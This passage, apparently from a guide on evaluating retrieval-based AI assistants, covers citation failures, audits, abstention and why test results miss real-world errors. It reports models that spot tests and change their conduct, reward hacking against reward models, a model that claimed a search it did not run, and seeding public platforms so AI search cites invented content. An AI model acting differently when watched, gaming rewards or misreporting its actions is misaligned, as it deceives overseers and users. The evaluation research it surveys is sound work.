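| Splitting and indexing | "Returns within 30 days" ends up in one passage and "members have 60 days" in the next | Look up the marked passage in the index, and check that it is complete and current |
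| Writing the search | The query leaves out that the customer is a member | Run a query written by a person. If it finds the passage, the automatic query is at fault |
| Ranking | The right passage comes twelfth, and only five reach the model | Compare how often the passage is among the 50 candidates with how often it is among the final five |
| Filling the context | The harness cuts the passage short, or buries it among irrelevant ones | Compare answers from the marked passage alone with answers from the full context |
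| Answering | The model contradicts the passage or adds details to it | Give the model only the marked passage, and grade the answers |
| Checking claims | The checker accepts a claim because the passage is about the same topic | Give the checker claims and passages that people have already judged |

The two tests in the middle of the pipeline together help locate the fault. If the model errs even with the marked passage alone, the fault is in how it answers, but if it errs only when the other four passages are present, the fault is in how the harness fills the context. Moving the marked passage within the context is also worth trying because, as Mishra and colleagues note, models often overlook relevant text in the middle of a long input.

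A little arithmetic helps to decide which stage to improve. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the right passage reaches the model, $a$ the accuracy when it does, and $b$ the accuracy when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is

$$r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Suppose the system finds the right passage for 90% of questions. It answers 95% of those questions correctly, and 30% of the rest, by guessing or from what the model learned in training. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 88.5%. Finding the passage for 95% of questions would raise this to 91.75%. Answering 98% of questions correctly when the passage is found, with retrieval still at 90%, would raise it to 91.2%.

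Of the 11.5% of answers that are wrong, 7 points come from missing passages and 4.5 from mistakes made with the right passage in the context. Perfect retrieval would raise accuracy to 95%, and perfect use of the passages would raise it only to 93%. But a one-point improvement in use of the passages adds 0.9 points of accuracy, compared with 0.65 for retrieval, so the choice depends on which improvement is easier to make.

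The two figures also affect each other. The easiest way to find the right passage more often is to send the model 20 passages instead of five. If this raises retrieval from 90% to 95% but the extra text lowers accuracy when the right passage is included from 95% to 91%, overall accuracy falls to just under 88%, a drop that an engineer who measured only retrieval would miss.

### Four properties of a citation

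A citation can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, the answer "You have 60 days" might come with a link to the shop's returns policy of June 2023.

- **The source exists.** The link leads to a real page. A program can check this by opening it.
- **The source supports the claim.** The page does say 60 days. A checker can establish this by comparing the sentence with the passage.
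- **The model relied on the source.** The answer came from the page and not from somewhere else, such as the model's training. To test this, an engineer can change "60" to "45" in a test copy of the page and run the question again. If the answer stays at 60, the page wasn't what determined it.
- **The source is true.** It isn't, because the shop has since changed its policy to 30 days. Only an independent record, such as the current policy, can reveal this.

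People often take the first or second property as proof of the fourth. Reliance gets the least attention, because a citation can look perfect without it. Suppose a shop's current page gives a return window of 30 days, and the model answers "30 days" with a link to that page, but only because that window is common in its training data. The answer is right until the shop changes the policy to 45 days, and then the system will keep answering "30 days" even when it retrieves the correct page.

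Researchers usually call this third property faithfulness. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on one open model with deliberately altered documents, in which the model attached up to 57% of citations afterwards to an answer it would have given anyway. The paper's own study uses the word differently, calling a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer, which is a failure of support.

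### Invented references

The easiest failure to detect is a link to a page that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how common such links are. They collected the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to 100 research questions, and that three more models cited in answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields. A program tried to open each address. If that failed, it looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted an address that didn't open as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it had none.

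Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses from the ten systems were invented, and between 5.4% and 18.5% didn't open at all. These systems date from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest share of invented addresses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports, had the highest. The method is approximate, because the archive has never held every page on the web. (The abstract also gives a total of 53,090 addresses for this part of the study, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.)

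The ratio of stale to invented addresses is a clue to why links are dead. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which suggests that the agent retrieved them from an outdated index. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no stale links, so they apparently made up every dead link they gave. A fresher index would reduce stale links but not invented ones.

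Rao and colleagues also report that research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from the Gemini agent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is below the average for the ordinary models, and two agents are too few to support a conclusion about research agents in general. Results also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links failed in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

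A small program called urlhealth tests a web address and reports whether it is live, stale or probably invented. With this program, three models could replace bad links before they finished an answer. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The fall is convincingly large, but the final figures need some caution. The program couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses, mostly because websites block automated visitors. A separate check with a real browser suggests that about nine in ten of these unclassified addresses work. The paper also reports that, after the correction, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were probably invented and 0.6% were dead, which is inconsistent. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, benefited much less. It ran the tool, then proposed the same rejected addresses again,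 in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

Even a perfect result would show only that the pages exist. A model pushed to supply working links could pass the test by citing a live page unrelated to the claim, so the shop should also check whether each page supports the claim it is cited for.

### Evidence that the model retrieves but doesn't use

Walters and colleagues studied a less obvious failure, in which a search returns the right page but the model still gives an outdated answer. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had stated for the tested models. The facts included football transfers, company results and medicine labels. A model that gives the old value is probably drawing on its training data or an old page.

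In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier, and cited PayPal's website, where an old article still described Chriss as chief executive.

Luna answered 53.6% of such requests from snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. To compare models fairly, the researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten saved search results for each fact. The models opened no page in 2.6% to 76.0% of cases, depending on the configuration. Luna's share dropped to 9.9%, so how often a model answers without opening a page depends on the harness as well as the model.

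| What the model did | Outdated answers | Citations that contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

These figures combine all seven configurations, so they don't prove that opening a page prevents errors. Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, also opened the fewest pages, and it might have made more errors anyway. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took 50 outdated claims about sport and put the relevant Wikipedia page directly into the prompt. When Gemma-4-31b had to find the page itself, it accepted 14 of the claims, all without opening a page. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. gpt-oss-20b went from accepting 11 of 47 claims to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B went from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so lack of access to the page explains only about half of its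 errors.

The second remedy was to repeat the whole request after each page the model opened, because by then the original question may be far back in the context. This corrected 41 of 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Rerunning only the failures overstates a remedy's effect, because some would pass on a second try anyway.

Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models to see what happens when the page is in the context and the answer is still wrong. They stated a footballer's old club in the prompt, added a page that named the new one, and estimated which club each layer favoured. When Qwen3-8B failed, its upper layers favoured the new club at first, but the last few favoured the old one. The same thing happened in gpt-oss-20b, while Gemma favoured the old club throughout. The page had some influence on all three models, so reliance on a source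 seems to be a matter of degree. The researchers didn't alter the layers to test whether this competition between the two clubs causes the errors.

A simple checker that opens each cited page and looks for the claimed value would have flagged most of the outdated answers in this study and very few of the current ones. When Luna and the other models gave outdated answers to open questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer. For current answers, 6 of 694 did. The checker would have missed the PayPal answer, though, because the old article supports it.

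The overall rates are low partly because the study required a fixed answer line, which in a separate check made Luna 17.5 points less likely to accept a false claim. Customers don't ask for a fixed answer line, so errors may be more common in ordinary use.

### What audits of real products have found

The largest test with human graders is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (on 2.5 Flash) and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

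In a 2025 study of AI assistants' answers about the news, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited source doesn't support and answers with no source. 20% had accuracy problems, and 14% lacked important context. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presents the 45% as the share of answers that misrepresent the news. That is too strong, since an entirely correct answer could count towards the 45% for lacking a link.

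Gemini's results show why accuracy and sourcing need separate scores. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, against 15–24% for the other three assistants, yet all four had significant accuracy issues in about a fifth of their answers. Many of the factual errors were outdated claims. In late May, for example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April.

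The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237 in the second round. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, which left out some fast-moving stories that are hard for assistants. Broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants treat their work, and they asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own sources where possible, which few users would do.

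These assistants are now more than a year old. A Polish research organisation presented a replication with similar results in January 2026, as Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

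In 2023 a New York court sanctioned an attorney for a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. Legal publishers now sell research tools that retrieve real cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They did better than GPT-4 alone, but still gave a false answer, or cited a source that didn't support it, 17% to 33% of the time. The tools may have changed since then. The legal equivalent of an outdated page is a real case that supports the claim but has since been overruled.

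Audit results depend heavily on how strict the graders are. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer about 2,100 questions with citations to YouTube videos. Three other models judged whether each of 11,943 claims had support in the video's transcript, title or description. They rated between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims as unsupported, depending on the judge. Compared with human graders, the strictest judge rejected some acceptable claims and the most lenient missed real errors, so the true share is probably somewhere in between. Contradictions were less common than added details, such as a precise percentage that nobody in the video mentions. Such details are hard to notice because precision makes a claim sound more reliable.

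Two audits before the US elections of November 2026 differed even more. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found a factual error in nearly 40% of answers from eight chatbots, while the non-profit IFPG found a clear one in 5.1% of answers from seven. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that the news agency that reported the 40% figure gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method, so readers of the coverage cannot tell why it is eight times IFPG's figure. Both audits found more errors in answers about how to vote. In IFPG's test, 13.9% of those answers were outdated or inaccurate. Forum AI gives the example of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which named election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

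Few auditors repeat their questions, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were generally right but could change from one day to the next. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

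Full Fact gives an example of an error that no link checker would find. Gemini was asked how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the official total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 to get 12,210. Both figures were real and the subtraction was correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer did too. A checker has to test how the answer was calculated as well as the numbers used.

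### Conflicting and unreliable sources

A search often returns pages that disagree. In the simplest case one page has replaced another, as with the shop's policies of 2023 and 2026. The harness can show the date of each passage and leave out pages that the shop has withdrawn. The newest page isn't always the most reliable, since a recent forum post may repeat an old rule, so the shop also needs to rank its sources, with the policy page above the help articles and both above customer reviews. If two sources of equal rank still disagree, the answer should report the disagreement rather than choose the claim that appears on more pages, because ten websites may have copied the same mistake.

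Some pages on the open web exist to influence AI systems' answers. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, examined 17,211 citations from ten AI search services. Depending on the service, between 20.5% and 70.8% of citations went to 20 websites. The researchers tested 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited sites, and on 15 a new user could open an account and post with little or moderate difficulty. When they published material about a concept they had invented, eight of the ten services cited it within a week.

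An invented concept is an easy case because no other pages contradict it, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably change answers on an established topic. But little contradicts a new rumour in its first few hours either. Before the November elections, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false accusation against a candidate in Texas. After fact-checkers published their findings, the same tools cited them, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. The tools may have summarised their sources accurately both times, and given better answers later only because the sources had improved.

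How often a service cites a website is therefore no evidence that the website is right. A company can limit the danger by restricting searches to sources it has approved and by considering who can publish on a site. For claims that could do serious harm, it can require confirmation from a second source that didn't copy the first. The shop can easily avoid the problem by answering policy questions only from its own pages.

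### When the system should abstain

A system that retrieves documents can abstain when its search finds nothing relevant, while a model working from memory has no such signal. In practice, assistants with search seldom abstain. The EBU and BBC counted 17 refusals in 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round. They also quote NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had started to search the web. A search nearly always returns something, and the model then writes an answer from it.

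In the earlier example, the system answered 88.5% of questions correctly and 11.5% wrongly. If it abstained whenever the right passage was missing, correct answers would fall by 3 percentage points to 85.5%, wrong answers would fall by 7 points to 4.5%, and it would abstain on the remaining 10%.

A real system can't detect missing passages perfectly. Suppose it abstains when the reranker gives a low score, and this catches 80% of the cases where the passage is missing but also stops 5% of the questions for which the search succeeded. The system then answers about 81.8% of questions correctly and 5.7% wrongly, and abstains on 12.5%. Under a scoring rule that subtracts points for wrong answers, this is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.15 times the credit for a right one. The penalty should probably be that high for a wrong promise about refunds, but probably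 not for a wrong answer about which colours the headphones come in.

The system should also abstain when equally good sources conflict on an important point, when the only source is too old for a fact that changes often, and when nobody knows the answer yet. A BBC grader complained that Gemini filled a gap in what is known with explanation, where a good journalist would have set out the limits of what is known.

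An assistant can abstain on one point and still answer the rest of a request. If the search finds the return policy but not the customer's order, the assistant can tell him that the window is 30 days and ask when he bought the headphones. If it finds no policy, it should say so and pass him to a person. The shop should keep a list of these cases, because when a question often ends in abstention, usually a page is missing or the search needs repair.

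## Why test results fail to predict errors in use

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 4% of its test questions wrong, but after release, people find errors in 9% of a random sample of its answers. Flawed test questions, contamination or drift could explain the difference, but such a difference can also appear on the first day, even when the answer key is sound and the model has never seen the questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert survey of the evidence, calls this an evaluation gap. It has several causes, and addressing one may not help with the others.

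### Tasks that differ from real requests

Statisticians call it distribution shift when the cases a system handles in use differ from those its developers trained or tested it on. Often the kinds of case are the same and only their proportions differ. For example, if emails with several questions are more common among a shop's customers than in its test, that alone could raise the error rate from 4% to 7%. Once the shop knows the real proportions, it can correct its estimate of the error rate by reweighting its test results.

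Reweighting can't account for requests that the test leaves out. If 5% of customers send a photo of their receipt and the assistant gets half of those wrong, the overall error rate rises to about 9%, but the test results don't show the increase.

Distribution shift affects language models differently from older, specialised systems. A program trained to predict sepsis from one hospital's records will almost certainly get worse at another hospital, or at the same one a few years later. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a general language model isn't trained for one clinical task or one group of patients, so it won't inevitably decline in this way. But it may still behave differently with different patients, prompts and working routines, in ways that are hard to predict, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next.

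A test can also measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability or behaviour the testers care about. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some invented tasks. Only 17.1% included any tasks chosen at random from a defined set, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half the articles gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers claimed.

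One of the review's examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. The percentages in the review are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. The review covers published research benchmarks, so a company's private tests may be better or worse.

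### Do scores predict results elsewhere?

A benchmark has predictive validity if systems that score well on it also do well later on the work that matters. Checking this takes a second measurement, but according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), people usually compare a new benchmark with an older one for the same ability, which may be invalid too.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on four popular common-sense benchmarks, on repaired versions of them, and on eight other tasks that need similar reasoning, such as keeping track of a character's false belief. They asked whether the common-sense scores helped predict how a family of models left out of the calculation would do on the eight tasks, beyond what model size and general ability already predicted. The scores helped most consistently with false beliefs and the plausibility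 of physical events, and hardly helped with sarcasm.

The repaired benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. Correcting bad questions makes a score more accurate, but the score may still have little to do with the job. The evidence is limited because the eight tasks are themselves short multiple-choice tests, one with only 31 questions, and the models are small or old by current standards.

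Results for agents are even less certain. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Patel and colleagues measured the correlation between the public ranking and a ranking on hidden tasks. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. For planning, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams. For carrying out the plans, it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues treat the second figure as only suggestive. They also write that aggregate scores don't predict what an operator would see in deployment, but that claim goes beyond this evidence, because the hidden tasks were also a test.

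### How people change the result

A test question for a shop's AI assistant might give the purchase date, the product and the customer's membership status. A real customer might just write "can I send these back?" and mention the date only if asked. Benchmarks usually leave out the back-and-forth needed to get these details.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared the answers AI models gave on their own with the answers people gave when they could consult a chatbot running on the same models. It used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Paid volunteers could discuss each question with the chatbot before answering. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two models from 2024.

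When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, their accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using them. Letting the models answer in their own words reduced the difference to 10 points. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

People left out parts of the question, which lowered accuracy, but they also caught some of the model's mistakes. The weaker Llama model made more mistakes for them to catch. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama by itself, but its lead was only 9 points among people who turned to the chatbot straight away and 5 among those who first tried the question themselves. A company that chose the more expensive model for its 25-point lead would have gained much less accuracy in use.

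The model's accuracy on a question was also a poor predictor of which questions people would get wrong with its help. The correlation was about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if using a chatbot made no difference. The size of these effects probably depends on the model, since a newer one might ask for missing details more often. The volunteers were also answering exam questions for ten cents per correct answer, rather than dealing with worries about their own money or health.

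There is evidence from real use in medicine, though it is cruder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Software developers have an unusually clear standard for finished work, which is whether a project's maintainers accept it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this standard to check SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a program tests whether a bug fix works. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

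Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the fixes that passed the tests.

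Some of the rejected fixes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke code elsewhere. The difference matters to anyone using the score, because a team might tidy up clumsy code in minutes but take days to find a hidden bug.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A human programmer reads the reviewer's comments and tries again, but each model had only one attempt. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the automatic tests. In a small check, this assumption was wrong for one issue in 27. But OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests are too strict. If they rejected more good fixes than METR's check suggests, the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

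The shop's returns assistant has the same problem. A grader can confirm that "30 days" is correct, but the customer also needs to know where to send the headphones and who pays the postage. An answer that leaves these out could pass every test, and the customer would still have to phone the shop.

### Errors too rare for the test

If a system completes 3,000 test requests without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the $3/n$ rule. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would make about 10,000 errors a day.

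Running ten million tests before every release is rarely practical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose getting more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it will produce the bad output. They do this either by running the prompt many times or by reading the token probabilities. An ordinary test records only whether the bad output appeared, so a prompt that looks harmless in a single run may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing it.

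They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a curve that describes how the worst case grows with the number of prompts:

$$-\ln p_n = A\,n^{-k}$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $A$ and $k$ come from the fit. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts produces the first two rows of this table:

| Share of prompts with a higher risk | Probability of the bad output |
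|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

The probability rises from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If it shrinks by the same factor each time, two more tenfold increases give $10^{-2.67}$ and then $10^{-1.78}$. No prompt in the test fails as often as once in a thousand runs, but the forecast failure rate for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is about one in 60.

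Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but it can separate a problem that will appear within a day from one that will take a week. Their method, which extrapolated from only the riskiest prompts, underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts.

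The forecast assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data, which Jones and colleagues checked only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. It also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the live ones. The second assumption is hard to meet, because attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers find uses that nobody tested. If 1% of live requests are of a kind missing from the test, the riskiest prompts may all be among them.

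Estimating a tiny probability for even one prompt can take many runs. An output that appears once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of appearing in 500. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs, called importance sampling. Researchers alter the model's internal signals so that it produces harmful outputs more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an error. 500 samples are then enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents its model would have to ask the provider to do it.

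### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. If a model is more careful during a test, the measured error rate will be too low, and adding more questions of the same kind won't correct it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or a real user. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called `solution.py`.

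A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. A more relevant measure is how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested unprompted. This happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in tests for deception and cheating, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A monitoring model judged that such reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in replays of real conversations. This is evidence of changed behaviour, but it depends on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and a model could also react to a test without writing about it.

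### When the score becomes the target

A measure tends to lose value once people are rewarded for improving it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Some of this happens even when everyone acts in good faith. If 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks pass or fail at random, an engineer who tries 50 equally good prompts and keeps the best will report a gain of about two percentage points that customers never see.

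Training can thoroughly exploit the flaws in a measure. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Bajaj describes how the trained model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The training charts look healthy because the reward keeps rising, even as the answers become less useful. To notice this, developers need a measure that the training doesn't optimise, such as fresh judgements from people.

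Managers can cause the same problem without training anything. Suppose the shop judges its assistant by how many conversations end without a transfer to staff. The quickest way to improve this figure is to make transfers hard to get. Customers with complicated problems then give up, and the shop counts their conversations as successes.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term proxy displacement for treating a convenient metric as the real goal without evidence that the two are correlated. It draws on 28 documented cases from education, healthcare and software engineering, in which systems with strong scores were often not useful. These cases can show how the problem arises, but not how common it is.

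### Replaying past conversations

The method that Williams and colleagues tested in the same paper tackles several of these causes together. Before releasing a new model, they replay real conversations with the old one:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow this, and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
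3. A program searches the replies for new kinds of bad behaviour.
4. A model grader measures how often each known kind occurs, and this rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Replayed conversations contain real requests, so their mix is close to that in actual use, and they contain few signs of a test. On three measures of whether the model recognised a test, they came within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations.

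Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between releases, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. They also compared the replay with OpenAI's older test, a set of difficult prompts from past conversations in which models had misbehaved. For behaviours that both methods covered, the replay was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%, barely better than chance.

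For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. They were better mainly when rates had changed a lot, in 8 of 11 such comparisons. That still makes replay useful, because large changes are what a company most needs to know about before release.

The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the software used for the replay and the live system. Without them, the largest error for any kind of behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

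The method has three other limits. The same grader produces both the forecast and the result, so if it misses a kind of error, both will leave it out and the forecast will look accurate. The replay covers only one reply, so it may not show errors that build up over a conversation. It will also probably miss very rare errors. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

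Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model could issue real refunds. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code from that time, and a database of earlier responses. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, so it couldn't tell them apart. When the imitating model didn't have these aids, its run was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

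### Live samples, field trials and outside evaluators

A company without OpenAI's resources can still draw its test questions at random from live traffic. Random selection matters because prompts chosen for past failures, like OpenAI's difficult prompts, are a poor guide to how common errors will be, even when they come from real conversations. The sample should also be recent, because in OpenAI's data the rates of bad behaviour often varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next.

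A field trial shows what customers do with an answer, which a replay or a live sample does not. It measures the outcome people care about while they use the system for real. METR ran a study of this kind in early 2025 and found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The result surprised METR and other experts because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. That benchmark doesn't measure how long developers take, so it couldn't have predicted the slowdown.

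The shop could assign customers at random to the assistant or a member of staff, and count how many later dispute a return. If 2% of customers dispute one after talking to staff, detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 customers in each group, and the shop would have to wait until their return windows had closed. Field trials are too slow for every change to a prompt, but they suit large decisions, such as whether to use the assistant at all. In their survey for NIST, Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on running field trials.

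Developers have an interest in good scores, and independent evaluators can help counter it. They can keep their tasks secret and measure outcomes that the developer would rather not. But they rarely have access to real conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they were right about which of two models would misbehave more. An outsider could use public conversations to spot large problems, but not to settle close comparisons. OpenAI ran this experiment on its own models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on another company's.

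### What an imperfect test is still good for

A test can give the wrong error rates and still rank two versions correctly. Suppose the shop's test questions are too easy, so every version errs twice as often in use as in the test. If version A errs on 4% of test questions and version B on 6%, their real rates are 8% and 12%, and the shop is still right to choose A. The ranking can be wrong when the test underestimates one version's error rate more than the other's. For example, engineers might tune B on the test questions until its test rate falls to 3%, even though it still errs more often than A in use.

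In several of the studies above, models ranked in the same order in use as in tests. GPT-4o beat Llama both alone and with people, though its lead was smaller with people. Maintainers accepted far more fixes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the automatic scores would suggest. METR says its results are no reason to stop comparing models with benchmarks.

Small differences in test scores are less reliable than large ones. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automatic tests on 61, 60 and 63 of METR's 95 tasks, but the maintainers found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially worse than the Claude models'.

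Benchmark scores also largely agree with each other. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that a program could use a model's other scores to predict its hidden scores on 35 of 49 benchmarks with a typical error below 15%. This suggests that many benchmarks reflect a shared general ability, so a model that leads on several of them is usually a reasonable first choice, and running another ten may add little information. But agreement between benchmarks doesn't establish that any of them predicts errors in use.

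Blocking a bad release is the least demanding use of a test. If a new version tells 12% of test customers the wrong return window and the old one told 4%, the shop can decide to keep the old version without knowing the true rates. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the errors the test could detect. To measure how much weaker, the shop can write down the error rate it expects before each release and compare it with the rate in the graded sample afterwards. If the real rate is about twice the forecast after each of several releases, the shop can double its next forecast. If the ratio varies widely, the shop should use the test only to stop bad versions and judge the rest through a staged rollout.

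## How commercial incentives affect error correction

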